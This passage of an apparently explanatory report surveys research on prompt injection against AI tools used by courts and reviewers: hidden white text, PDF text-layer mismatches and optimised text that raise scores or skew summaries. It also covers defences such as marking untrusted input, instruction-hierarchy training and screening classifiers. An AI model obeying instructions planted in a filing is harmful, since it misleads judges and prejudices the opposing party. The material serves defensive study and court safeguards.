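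Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a larger test on models that grade or compare texts. They used five models and four tasks, with 50 items per task, and counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. When the instruction was in the submitted text, as it would be in a petition, the simplest attack succeeded 42% of the time, and one that the researchers adjusted to the models' responses succeeded 53%.

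GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest models in the test, followed the simplest planted instruction in about 30% of trials, compared with roughly 60% for three open models. The exact figures may be inaccurate, because the averages by model and by task differ by about two points when they should agree, and the margins of error are narrower than 200 yes-or-no trials would normally allow. These problems are much too small to explain the gap between the stronger and weaker models.

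Comparisons were harder to corrupt than scores. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) asked two small open models which of two answers was better. A simple planted instruction reversed the choice about 5% of the time. Random text of similar length reversed it 1.2% to 1.5% of the time, so the instruction itself accounts for about four percentage points.

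Text that the researchers optimised against the model succeeded more than 30% of the time. To optimise it, they needed to see the probabilities behind the model's answers. A litigant normally cannot see these for a court's tool, but could if the court used an openly available model. The study does not report how many comparisons its percentages are based on, and the researchers did not test whether swapping the order of the two answers changed the result.

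### Why there is no single rate

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 works on models that evaluate text, selected from 863, lists success rates from about 70% to 99% for several attacks on scores and comparisons. These attacks were mostly against models that developers have since replaced. Only nine of the 45 works were mainly about attacks, and they measured success in different ways.

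An attack's success rate in one test may not hold in another. According to the survey, the inventors of one attack method reported success rates of 89% to 99%, but when Maloyan and colleagues tried it on their two small models, it succeeded 23% to 24% of the time. The models and test conditions differed, so both results could be correct. Another study in the survey found that changing only the operator's prompt template could shift a system's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A court could therefore buy a model that tested well and lose much of that robustness through the prompt template its staff write.

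The survey also supports the finding that comparisons are harder to manipulate than scores. In a comparison, a planted text has to outweigh a rival text that the model processes at the same time, rather than only raise its own document's score. This difference may matter in court, because a tool that summarises a single petition is similar to a model that scores a single essay, while a tool that drafts from both sides' papers also has the opponent's arguments in its input. Nobody has tested whether having those arguments in the input protects the draft.

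### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Submitting a paper for peer review is probably the closest everyday parallel to filing a document in court. In both cases, the author submits a long document, wants a favourable decision and may suspect that the reader will use AI. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 *Nature* report that authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now classifies this as research misconduct.

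The 2025 experiments gave mixed results. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, added a widely reported instruction to 1,441 papers, and the average rating rose by about 0.35 points to 7.21. This small average rise could hide large jumps for a minority of papers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found a clear effect on most models but little or none on two. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (December 2025) reported that ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro gave higher ratings for clarity, novelty and overall quality.

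Li and colleagues then ran the most informative of these tests, giving 12 models 898 papers from three conferences, with and without one hidden instruction. Of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash scored below eight out of ten without the instruction, 76% got a higher score with it, and 71% reached eight or more, which the researchers treat as acceptance level. For GPT-5.4, only 9.5% of such papers got a higher score and 1.8% reached that level. Both models were recent, so a court cannot assume that a new model will resist planted instructions.

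GPT-5.4 also grades severely. Without a planted instruction, it scored about nine in ten papers or more below eight, so scores often had to rise further to reach the acceptance threshold. That may make the model look more resistant than it is when measured at that threshold, but it doesn't explain why so few scores rose at all.

Other attacks could succeed more often than these results show. Li and colleagues tested one main instruction and one way of hiding it, and when they varied the wording on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate changed greatly. All the papers they used were about machine learning, and they tested no defences.

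### The 2026 grading tests

The best independent evidence on stronger models comes from *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which reports roughly 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. Each model graded each paper ten times under each of seven conditions, on a scale from zero to ten. Repeating the trials matters because a model can give the same paper different marks on different runs. Six of the conditions included an instruction to award full marks.

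Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed, and the effects on GPT-5.2 were too small to matter in practice. Gemini 3 Pro was more susceptible, and some versions of the instruction raised its scores on the longer research papers by more than ten percentage points. The instructions raised scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

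The Gemini result matters for courts because case files are often longer than student essays. A tool that passes a test on short documents may do worse on an appeal with annexes.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested a simple grading prompt that had no safeguard against prompt injection. The planted instruction raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least two points, and one gained 16.

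Wanjura and colleagues used only simple plain-text instructions and warn that more sophisticated attacks may work better. Their test is still relevant to the cases known so far, because the texts that judges found in Parauapebas and Connecticut were also fairly crude. Such text would probably have had little effect on the *score* given by one of the stronger models tested, but it would be unwise to assume the same about a smaller model that a court chose because it was cheap.

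Models that resist a planted instruction seldom mention it. The three frontier model families pointed out the planted text in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, did so in 0.1%. ChatGPT mentioned the instruction in Elliott's motion only when 404 Media asked. A court that relies on its model to report planted text would miss most failed attempts and would have no reason to expect a warning about successful ones.

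Developers also publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The tests usually involve AI agents that browse the web or operate other software, and an attack counts as successful if the agent takes an action its user didn't want. A low success rate is encouraging, but these tests don't measure whether a planted instruction can make a model leave the respondent's best argument out of a summary.

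The table sets out the main scoring and comparison tests.

| Test | Models | Task and size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Six, from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1 | Simple sums in four PDF exercises, apparently one run per condition | GPT-4o usually followed hidden text; reasoning models did not |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Grading and comparing, 50 items for each of four tasks | 42% to 53% success for the simplest and the adjusted instructions in submitted text |
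| Maloyan and colleagues | Two small open models | Choosing between two answers | About 5% for simple instructions, over 30% for optimised text |
| Li and colleagues | 12, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Reviews of 898 papers | Higher scores for 9.5% of low-scoring papers with GPT-5.4, 76% with Gemini 3 Flash |
| Wanjura and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o mini | Grading 144 papers, ten times per condition | Average rise of 2.6 percentage points for the first three, nearly 20 for GPT-4o mini |

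### From a score to a summary

When a model scores a paper, a researcher can measure the effect of a planted instruction by running the paper with and without it and subtracting the scores. Summaries are harder to test because a summary can favor one side while containing only true statements, for example by giving the appellant six sentences and the respondent one. Researchers have to decide how large a shift in emphasis counts as success before they can measure a success rate, and two lawyers could reasonably disagree about that.

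In a tool that summarises petitions, the instruction would also have to make the model omit, soften or add something across several paragraphs. In the grading tests, the model was already going to produce a mark, and the instruction told it to give full marks. Changing a summary might be harder, because the rest of the case file would keep the model closer to the facts. It might also be easier, because a small omission conflicts less openly with the operator's instructions than a perfect score for a poor essay does.

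There is some evidence that planted instructions can affect a review's score and text separately. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, ratings rose while the mix of topics in the written reviews stayed almost the same. Li and colleagues found something closer to the reverse in the most resistant models. GPT-5.4 seldom raised a score, but its reviews of about a third of the low-scoring papers contained fewer negative points after the researchers added the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised scores in only about a tenth of cases, but its reviews contained fewer negative points for 39% of the low-scoring papers.

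Some of that softening may be due to chance. Any change to the input can alter a review, and the measure counts the reviews that lost a criticism without comparing them with those that gained one. A fair comparison would add harmless text of the same length and count the criticisms again, much as Maloyan and colleagues did with random text. Still, the result is a good reason not to certify a summarising tool based on its scores, because a judge would read the summary without seeing the score and might be influenced by a missing criticism even if the score had not changed.

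*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested planted text in 50 rejected papers, recording both the score each AI review system gave and the score a separate model predicted. The text had only a mild effect on one system judged by its own score, and on a different system judged by the separate model's score. A supplier could make either product look safe by choosing the score that showed the smaller effect.

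Planted instructions can change free-text answers. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a goal hidden in the model's context influenced more than 40% of the answers to ordinary requests from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In all the models tested, the goal influenced answers far more often when it was close to the subject of the user's question. The study tested attacks on the memory of AI agents, so the rate for petitions may differ. But an instruction to favour an appeal would normally appear in the appeal itself, so it would be close to the subject of a question about that appeal.

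### Tests on summaries and legal material

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Penghui Li, 2026) tested four chat assistants and four coding agents as their developers offered them in October 2026. The assistants were asked only to summarise a file. The content that reached the model differed from what a person would see when opening the document, but the files contained no planted instructions.

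In 64% of 400 trials, the system gave the misleading version without noting any discrepancy. The trials used five deliberately constructed scenarios, each repeated ten times per system, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary office files mislead a model. The results do show that a model that resists commands can still be misled. When Li gave the extracted text, which contained no commands, directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, all three repeated the misleading content in every trial.

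How the file reached the model made a large difference. Anthropic's chat assistant accepted the misleading version in 80% of trials and its coding agent in 24%, mainly because the agent inspected the files more thoroughly. A success rate measured on a model therefore doesn't establish the rate for a court tool built on it, which could be higher or lower depending on how the tool reads documents.

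Hidden text in a filing need not contain instructions. Most of the hidden text that the STF found in the quota case was legal argument, which a model might treat as part of the appeal. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that over 90% of the hidden injections in real résumés contained no explicit instruction. If litigants behave like job applicants, tests that use only explicit instructions will miss the most common form of manipulation.

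Studies of legal questions suggest that models rely too readily on authoritative-looking material. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, and gave models reference texts with misleading changes, such as an altered date for when a rule took effect. The models tended to rely on the altered texts even though the prompt allowed them to disregard doubtful material, and larger models were more prone to this. Most of the models were small or from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

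An earlier study, *J&H* (2025), inserted misleading material, such as a supposed expert opinion, into criminal cases that models had to judge. Giving the models the closest legal provision made them more robust but did not solve the problem. Asking them to reason through the elements of the crime sometimes made the results worse.

Neither study used planted instructions. A party has always been able to cite a repealed law, and the opponent can point out the error if the citation is visible. The studies are still relevant to predicted judgments because they show that a model can reach the wrong legal answer while following its operator's instructions.

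Techdirt mentions informal trials by lawyers, including one by Carolyn Elefant. The trial on Elliott's motion used one document and one chatbot. Such trials can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens, since the same model may respond differently the next day.

For a proper test, researchers would take closed cases, add instructions like those courts have found, and run the court's own tool many times with and without them. Lawyers who did not know which outputs came from the altered cases could then check whether each output included both sides' main arguments. For Brazil, the test would have to be in Portuguese, whereas the main peer-review and grading experiments used papers in English.

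### Fifty thousand attempts

A court AI tool that obeys planted instructions 1% of the time would be expected to produce 500 altered outputs if it read 50,000 documents that each contained one. A tool that obeys 20% of the time but reads only 100 such documents would be expected to produce 20. If each altered output did the same harm, the first tool would do 25 times as much damage despite obeying less often.

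More generally, the expected number is a product:

altered outputs = documents filed × share carrying an instruction × share a model reads × success rate

Halving any one of these factors halves the result. A supplier can reduce the success rate but has little control over how many people try. That number depends more on the chance of punishment and on what lawyers believe they could gain.

No reliable figure exists for the share of court filings that carry planted text. Among résumés, the share was about 1% and had risen noticeably over one to two years. If a model read one party document from each of the STJ's 508,666 new cases in 2025, 1% of those documents carried an instruction, and 1% of the instructions worked, about 51 outputs would change in a year. All three assumptions are guesses, and the résumé rate may be a poor guide to court filings because lawyers can lose their licence.

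At a 1% success rate, the 83 attempts that *Fantástico* counted in Brazilian courts would alter fewer than one output on average, and the chance of altering at least one would be slightly better than even. The absence of any confirmed success in Brazil is therefore only weak evidence that the tools are safe. Even if every attempt had reached a model, there may have been too few for a rare failure to appear.

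A court cannot fully control the share of its documents that language models read. The machine-learning conference ICML 2026 barred some of its reviewers from using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under that ban admitted in a later survey that they had used one. The true share could be higher, because people who ignored the ban may have been less willing to answer. Court staff face different rules and penalties, but a court that bans chatbots should not assume the share is zero.

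The estimate of 500 also depends on the planted instructions being as varied as those in the test. A tool that follows 1% of instructions on average might follow each one in 1% of attempts, or it might follow one instruction in a hundred every time and the rest never. Penghui Li's results with chat assistants were closer to the second pattern, as most scenarios misled a given assistant either in all ten trials or in none.

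Now suppose one law firm puts the same hidden paragraph into the template for 50,000 near-identical consumer claims. If the court's tool is vulnerable to that paragraph, almost all the outputs could change. Otherwise, perhaps none would. The average across many such firms is still 500 changed outputs, but no single court would see that average. With a shared tool such as Galileu, the number of changed outputs in the bad case would be even larger.

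The firm would have trouble finding a planted paragraph that works, since it cannot see what the court's tool produces. If the court used a model that anyone can buy or download, the firm could test paragraphs on that model, though the court's own prompts and document intake might change the result. Filing many similar cases would also give the firm repeated chances to learn from outcomes, such as which claims move through the queue unusually fast.

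## Can hidden text be separated out before a model reads a file?

Software should be able to remove the crude hidden instructions that courts have found so far, such as those in white text, before they reach the model and affect its output. A file records the color of its text, but software can use that to find white text only if it keeps the formatting when it extracts the text.

Two published approaches try to catch hidden text before the model receives it. One uses the file's formatting to work out what a reader would see. The other makes an image of the page, reads the text in the image, and compares it with the file's text layer. Neither removes visible instructions. If a petition contains, in ordinary black type, an instruction that any AI system should favour the claimant, both approaches will correctly classify it as visible, and the model will receive it.

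### Sorting text by what a reader would see

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) recommends using the formatting information, in the technical note that its plenary approved in June. Put in order, its version of document intake works like this:

1. The software extracts the text of the petition, its attachments, images and metadata. For each passage it keeps the font size, colour, contrast with the background, position on the page and layer, as well as opacity, rotation and any overlap with other objects.
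2. It labels each passage with the document and page it came from.
3. It separates the text that a person would see in normal reading from anything suspect, such as tiny or pale text, hidden layers, comments, unusual metadata and words outside the visible page.
4. It sends only the visible text to the model, still labelled as untrusted data.
5. It stores the suspect text with its location and the technical reason for setting it aside, so that a person can review it.

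The CNJ would prefer this work to be done by a system separate from the AI tool that writes the summary or draft. Several tools could then use the same cleaned text. However, the CNJ places secure extraction and the separation of suspect text in the second of its three levels of safeguards, so a court could adopt all the first-level measures and still feed hidden white text to its model.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested how much formatting information helps detect hidden instructions. The study generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with a planted instruction, and tried several detectors on 2,919 files held back for testing. PromptGuard, a program that classifies suspicious text, received only the extracted words and caught 25% of the files with planted instructions. Detectors that used only the formatting also did badly, and one scored about as well as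 flagging every file would. A detector that used both words and formatting missed 2 of the 973 files with planted instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%.

The researchers made half of those harmless files by editing the same documents they used for the planted files, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing edits. The published accuracy figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of these variants, which accounted for nearly all its false alarms. Real filings edited for innocent reasons may also set off more alarms than unedited ones. On one type of disguised text left out of its training, the detector ranked the planted file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

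The test included no scans, which need separate handling. A scan's OCR layer is invisible, so a rule that sets aside all invisible text would set aside the whole document. A court can avoid this by running its own OCR on scanned pages and giving the model that text instead of the filer's text layer.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) shows that a PDF can display one set of words and yield another when software extracts the text. Sorting text by visibility can also miss this kind of mismatch, because the page need not contain any small or pale text for a check to find. Liu and Ming also tested an extraction program advertised as filtering out prompt injection, and found that it removed some kinds of hidden text but let many others through.

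### Comparing the page with its text layer

Comparing the page image with the text layer can reveal these mismatches too, because the result does not depend on how they were created. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that makes this comparison for selected passages. The tool first searches the text layer for passages that resemble known instructions to AI systems. It then runs OCR on an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear, and reports any passage that is missing from the OCR output.

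Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. It flagged three (0.092%), all false alarms. In two, the OCR had misread letters outside the English alphabet, so a Brazilian court would need OCR that reads accented Portuguese letters well. Murray also ran the tool on 119 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers, that contained instructions to AI. It flagged all 113 with hidden instructions and none of the six with visible ones.

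The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, some of which the tool also looks for. The tool's default list is in English. The tool would also have missed most of the hidden text in the STF quota case, because that text was legal argument and did not resemble an instruction. A court could compare every word instead, but then any OCR mistake could cause a false alarm.

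The comparison is also slow. Murray's tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. Liu and Ming found that converting pages to images and running OCR on them took more than 20 seconds per paper on average, while their scanner, which inspects the file's internal structure, took less than 0.3 seconds. For 100,000 files of that length, one machine would need about 23 days for the OCR and about eight hours for the scanner. A large court could afford the extra machines, though case files are often longer than research papers and so would take more time.

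Liu and Ming recommend scanning every file quickly and comparing the page with the text layer only for files the scanner flags. This saves most of the computing time, but a file the scanner misses never gets the more thorough check. The scanner caught all 25 manipulations its rules were designed to catch. It also flagged five of seven samples from another group's toolkit, and the two it missed used methods outside its scope.

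A court can also give the model only what OCR or an image-reading model finds on the page, and ignore the text layer. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatches between page and text, provided the system does it for every page. In Google's Gemini 3 web chat, none of the 25 manipulations worked in shorter documents, but 21 worked in a much longer one, apparently because the service had switched to extracting the text. Users got no sign of the change, so a court's contract should require the system to read every page this way.

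If the system reads only the image, OCR can misread a date or a sum of money that was correct in the text layer. The court also has no record of what was hidden, unless the system extracts the text layer as well.

### Why the court should keep what it sets aside

If a court's software deleted hidden text without telling anyone, the model would be equally well protected, but nobody would have a reason to look at the original filing, which would normally still be in the court's records. The hidden text may be the main evidence of misconduct. At Parauapebas and in Connecticut, the judges inferred intent largely from the content of the hidden text. If the software had silently removed it, the people who filed it could have tried again in the next case without any risk.

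The opposing party also has an interest in knowing, because its lawyers' own AI tool may not filter anything.

Silent deletion can harm an honest filer too. Suppose the software mistakes a pale grey footnote for hidden text and removes it, and that footnote was the party's only answer to a missed deadline. The summary would omit the point, and neither the party nor the judge would know that the model had never received it. A record of the removal would let someone find and correct the mistake.

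The CNJ therefore advises courts not to discard suspect text without a record. It suggests adding a certificate to the case file. The certificate could state which document contained the text, what kind of text it was, when it was detected, what the system did with it, and which versions of the model and its instructions were in use.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) goes further and proposes a system that would let an outsider check how the institution itself handled a grant application. The software first computes a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then produces a standardised copy that contains only the readable text and its section structure, and fingerprints that too. It also looks for wording that resembles instructions, invisible characters and other anomalies,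 and lists them in a report that accompanies the evaluation. The model evaluates the standardised copy in a protected part of the computer, and the computer signs a record that links both fingerprints to the model, the scoring criteria and the result.

Courts could use the fingerprints because a losing party may suspect the court of altering or omitting part of a filing. An auditor could run the same conversion on the original file and check that it produces the same copy. A match would show that nobody had altered the copy, but not that the conversion was any good, since software that dropped every footnote would also pass. Bicakci acknowledges that the conversion cannot anticipate every way of hiding text, and gives no test results. The design also serves funders who want to keep their scoring criteria secret from applicants. Courts do not share that aim, but the document handling would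 work without the secrecy.

### Hidden text with an innocent cause

Much of the hidden text in court files probably has nothing to do with AI. The most common kind is likely the OCR layer in a scan. Its words should roughly match the visible page, so comparing the two can usually rule it out as a hidden injection, although a poor scan may produce nonsense that doesn't match.

Accessibility descriptions, such as hidden text describing an accident photograph for a blind reader, will not match any words on the page. A detector that flags every mismatch would penalise people who make their filings accessible. Alcântara (2026), in *Prompt injection em documentos judiciais*, notes that AI features in office software can write elaborate descriptions that go beyond what the image shows. A lawyer might therefore file an argumentative description without having written or read it.

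Templates leave remnants as well, such as a clause from an earlier contract that somebody coloured white instead of deleting. Business software can add footers in type too small to read. Failed redactions need more care, as when a black box covers a witness's name but the name remains in the text layer underneath. Setting that text aside keeps the name out of a summary, but if the court then copies the text into a public certificate, it publishes the name. The certificate should therefore describe the hidden text and give its location, and the court should restrict access to the exact words until somebody has read them.

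Alcântara suggests three kinds of evidence for judging whether hidden text was planted or is there by accident: the technical feature that hides the text, what the text says, and whether the same pattern appears in other documents from the same source. What the text says is the most reliable of these, because no ordinary software fault produces a command to an AI system.

The other two can mislead. OCR programs routinely use an invisible-text setting for the text layer of a scan, though Alcântara gives that setting as an example of a feature with no legitimate use in legal writing. A repeated pattern may only mean that a firm uses the same template or software for everything. Liu and Ming's scanner warned of incomplete font information in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, compared with 0.24% of ordinary PDFs from the web. They checked 30 of the warnings by hand and found that all were harmless,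 mostly a by-product of typesetting software that many academics use. A law firm using similar software could trigger the same warning with every filing.

A false accusation can do serious damage before anyone corrects it, especially if the bar suspends the lawyer at the start, as in Rondônia. Even without a sanction, the lawyer's client may have to continue before a judge who has been told that the lawyer tried to manipulate the court. Alcântara warns that an accusation requires examining the page itself closely, since the accused can otherwise answer that automatic formatting happened to make the text match the background.

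### Twenty-two flags for every planted instruction

Suppose a court receives 100,000 files, 100 of which contain planted instructions. Its detector catches 95% of those 100 files and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 files correctly, misses five, and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless files. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, or about 4.5%, are correct.

Most flags from a "95% accurate" detector are false, because harmless files outnumber planted ones by 999 to one, and a small error rate among the harmless files produces far more flags than the planted files do.

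The table applies different error rates to the same 100,000 files. The last two rows use published test results, which may not hold for court filings.

| Detector | Planted files caught | False flags | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Catches every planted file, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
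| Rates in Murray's tests | 100 | 92 | 52% |
| Rates in Thienpreecha and Subramanian's test | About 100 | About 4,000 | 2.4% |

Catching the last five planted files hardly changes the share of flags that are genuine, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to about half. A supplier who advertises only the share of attacks its product catches therefore leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters most to an innocent lawyer. Murray's low false alarm rate came partly from ignoring text that did not resemble an instruction, so a court that wants to find hidden legal argument will probably have to accept more false alarms.

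The share of flags that are genuine also depends on how common planted instructions are. If 1% of the files carried one, as in the study of résumés, the detector in the first row would raise 950 true flags and 1,980 false ones, so about a third of its flags would be genuine. No court knows what percentage of its own files carry planted instructions, so it can't say how far to trust a flag until people have checked many of them.

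A person should therefore open the original of each flagged file and read the hidden words. Software should not reject the filing, notify the bar or tell the judge that a lawyer has attempted fraud, because in the example it would be wrong about 1,998 of the 2,093 flagged files. At three minutes a file, checking them all would take about 105 hours. That is manageable for a court with 100,000 files, but the work is monotonous, and someone who has just dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss the genuine one as well. The court can reduce that risk by showing the checker the hidden words next to an image of the page, and by putting text addressed to an AI system at the top of the queue.

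The absence of a flag is much stronger evidence in this example. Only five of the 97,907 unflagged files contain a planted instruction, or about one in 19,600. That rate holds only if the detector catches 95% of the planted instructions people file, including those hidden by methods its developers never tested.

### What courts have published

No published figure shows what share of planted instructions any court's system catches, or how often it flags harmless files. Courts and the press have instead reported individual discoveries and totals. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, November 2026) reported that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Luis Felipe Salomão, an STJ judge, said all the systems in daily use have barriers against this kind of fraud.

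Forty discoveries don't show how well the STJ's checks work. If the checks catch 95% of planted instructions, they missed about two, but if they catch only 20%, they missed about 160.

A court could measure its own detection and false-alarm rates without waiting for real attacks. It could run the altered copies of closed cases that it would use to test its model through document intake too, and count how many planted instructions the system catches. To estimate false alarms, it could run the system on a random sample of ordinary filings and have people check every flag. The CNJ recommends testing the whole route a document takes, including OCR, as well as the model, and warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security. If the court published the overall rates, lawyers and judges would know how much weight a flag deserves. The court could keep the list of methods that got past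 the detector confidential.

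## What protects a court when an instruction reaches the model?

Document intake can keep hidden text from reaching a model, but it doesn't stop an instruction in ordinary black type. Protection then depends on the model and the software around it. Developers can mark a petition as untrusted, train the model to give it less authority, screen it with another program, or limit what the tool can do after reading it.

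Each of these defences has reduced attacks in at least some published tests, but none has removed the risk. Most of the tests concern AI agents, which send emails or change files. The strongest defences work by restricting such actions, so they do much less to protect a tool that only writes summaries.

### Marking the petition as untrusted

The easiest defence is to tell the model which part of its input comes from a litigant. The court's software puts markers around the petition, and the standing instructions state that nothing inside the markers is a command. The CNJ recommends wrapping and labelling all case documents this way.

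According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), the developers of one marking method cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in 2024, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed scheme can imitate it. The reduction was smaller in a later test on agents, *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), where more than 20% of attacks succeeded with no defence and over 10% still succeeded when the software marked the untrusted text or repeated the user's request.

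Gros and Gleave (2026) tested a more formal kind of marking in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. Some developers specify that their models should give the least authority to text returned by an outside tool, such as a search engine. The researchers therefore presented untrusted text as if a tool had returned it. Seven models graded or compared answers while an automated attacker searched for text that would win a favourable verdict. Presenting the text as a tool result raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. The researchers suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as facts.

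A plain written warning worked better, but only for some models. When the models marked maths answers right or wrong, a warning in the standing instructions cut the attack success rate from 43% to 2% for GPT-5.4, but only from 75% to 65% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. When the researchers combined the warning with the tool layout, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 63% of the time, so adding the tool layout cancelled the warning's benefit.

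Warnings can also make a tool worse at its ordinary work. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate from zero to three how well a passage answered a search query. They inserted random sentences into good passages and counted how often the altered passages still got full marks. A defensive prompt, which told the model not to give full marks to passages with unrelated content, cut that share from about 42% to about 10%, though about nine in ten altered passages still scored two or more. But the model's ratings also moved further from those of human raters, with the average error rising from 0.56 to 0.64 points on one set of queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on another.

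The inserted sentences were not instructions, so the experiment is better evidence of a defensive prompt's drawbacks than of its effect on prompt injection. Those drawbacks could cause problems for a court, because a petition is full of demands and a model strictly instructed to distrust demands might leave a legitimate one out of the summary.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from, usually with the operator first, the user next and outside documents last. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini this way at OpenAI. During training, another model kept writing instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, and ordinary code checked which instructions GPT-5-Mini had followed.

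The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Their success rate fell to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own answers for violations. The trained model's scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

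The 11.7% is a rate per task, and testers averaged about 52 attempts at each task. Only about 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded. A litigant who files one petition and never sees the tool's output is closer to making a single attempt. A firm that files thousands of similar claims has more chances.

Ranking instructions does not fully protect summaries, because it only settles conflicts. Under the rule that Guo and colleagues used, the model ignores a lower-ranked instruction if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and may otherwise follow it. If a court's standing instructions ask only for a summary of an appeal, a line in the appeal asking for its strongest argument to come first does not conflict with them. The court should therefore state that requests in documents must not affect the content, order or emphasis of a summary. The OpenAI test can't show how well this would work, because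 its tasks had rules that code could check, such as never revealing a PIN, and no simple program can check emphasis.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) describes a model trained to consider whether each instruction in a document is relevant to the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models. This is a strong result for agents, because an instruction to forward someone's emails is irrelevant to booking a hotel. Relevance is a weaker test in court, because an instruction about how to summarise a petition is relevant to the task of summarising it.

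### Screening the text first

A separate program can read the petition before the main model does and flag anything that looks like an attack. Many products use small classifiers for this because they are fast and cheap to run. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven of them on legal contracts, which are more like court filings than the material used in most other tests is. The researchers work for a company that sells contract-review software.

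The eleven classifiers did so badly that the researchers consider none usable for this purpose. Two flagged all 510 public contracts that had nothing planted in them. Another flagged none of these, but it was no better than chance at telling an altered contract from the original. None of the classifiers clearly beat a list of five simple search patterns.

The scores depended mostly on which contract a classifier was reading, and much less on whether the contract contained a planted instruction. In a court, a party whose documents happen to be long or heavily formatted could therefore attract more suspicion than its opponent. Updates don't always help. The first version of one developer's classifier flagged 0.6% of the company's own clean contracts, and the second flagged 61%.

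General-purpose language models were much better screeners. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished every altered contract from its original and flagged no clean ones. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well, but it also flagged about 80% of contracts containing a harmless note that asked AI reviewers to mention the effective date. It might also flag a filing in which a litigant openly asks that no AI summarise it. When Opus checked only the passages that Haiku had flagged, those false alarms disappeared. Together, the two models caught 90% of the planted instructions at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

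Opus's perfect record probably rests on a small sample. The paper gives false-alarm rates of 1.67% and 5.00% for Haiku, which match one and three contracts out of 60 but no whole number of contracts out of the full collections of 683 and 510. If the researchers also tested Opus on 60 contracts from each collection, it raised no false alarms in 120 contracts. As a rule of thumb, when something happens zero times in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 120 contracts, that is 2.5%, or 2,500 false alarms in 100,000 files.

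Screeners also tend to look for instructions, so a false statement that contains no instruction can escape them. All eleven classifiers failed on text that claimed someone had already settled the question under review, though the language models caught some of it. Such claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test in which planted comments saying that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. In court, the opponent can also answer a false claim if it is visible.

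### Limiting what the tool can do

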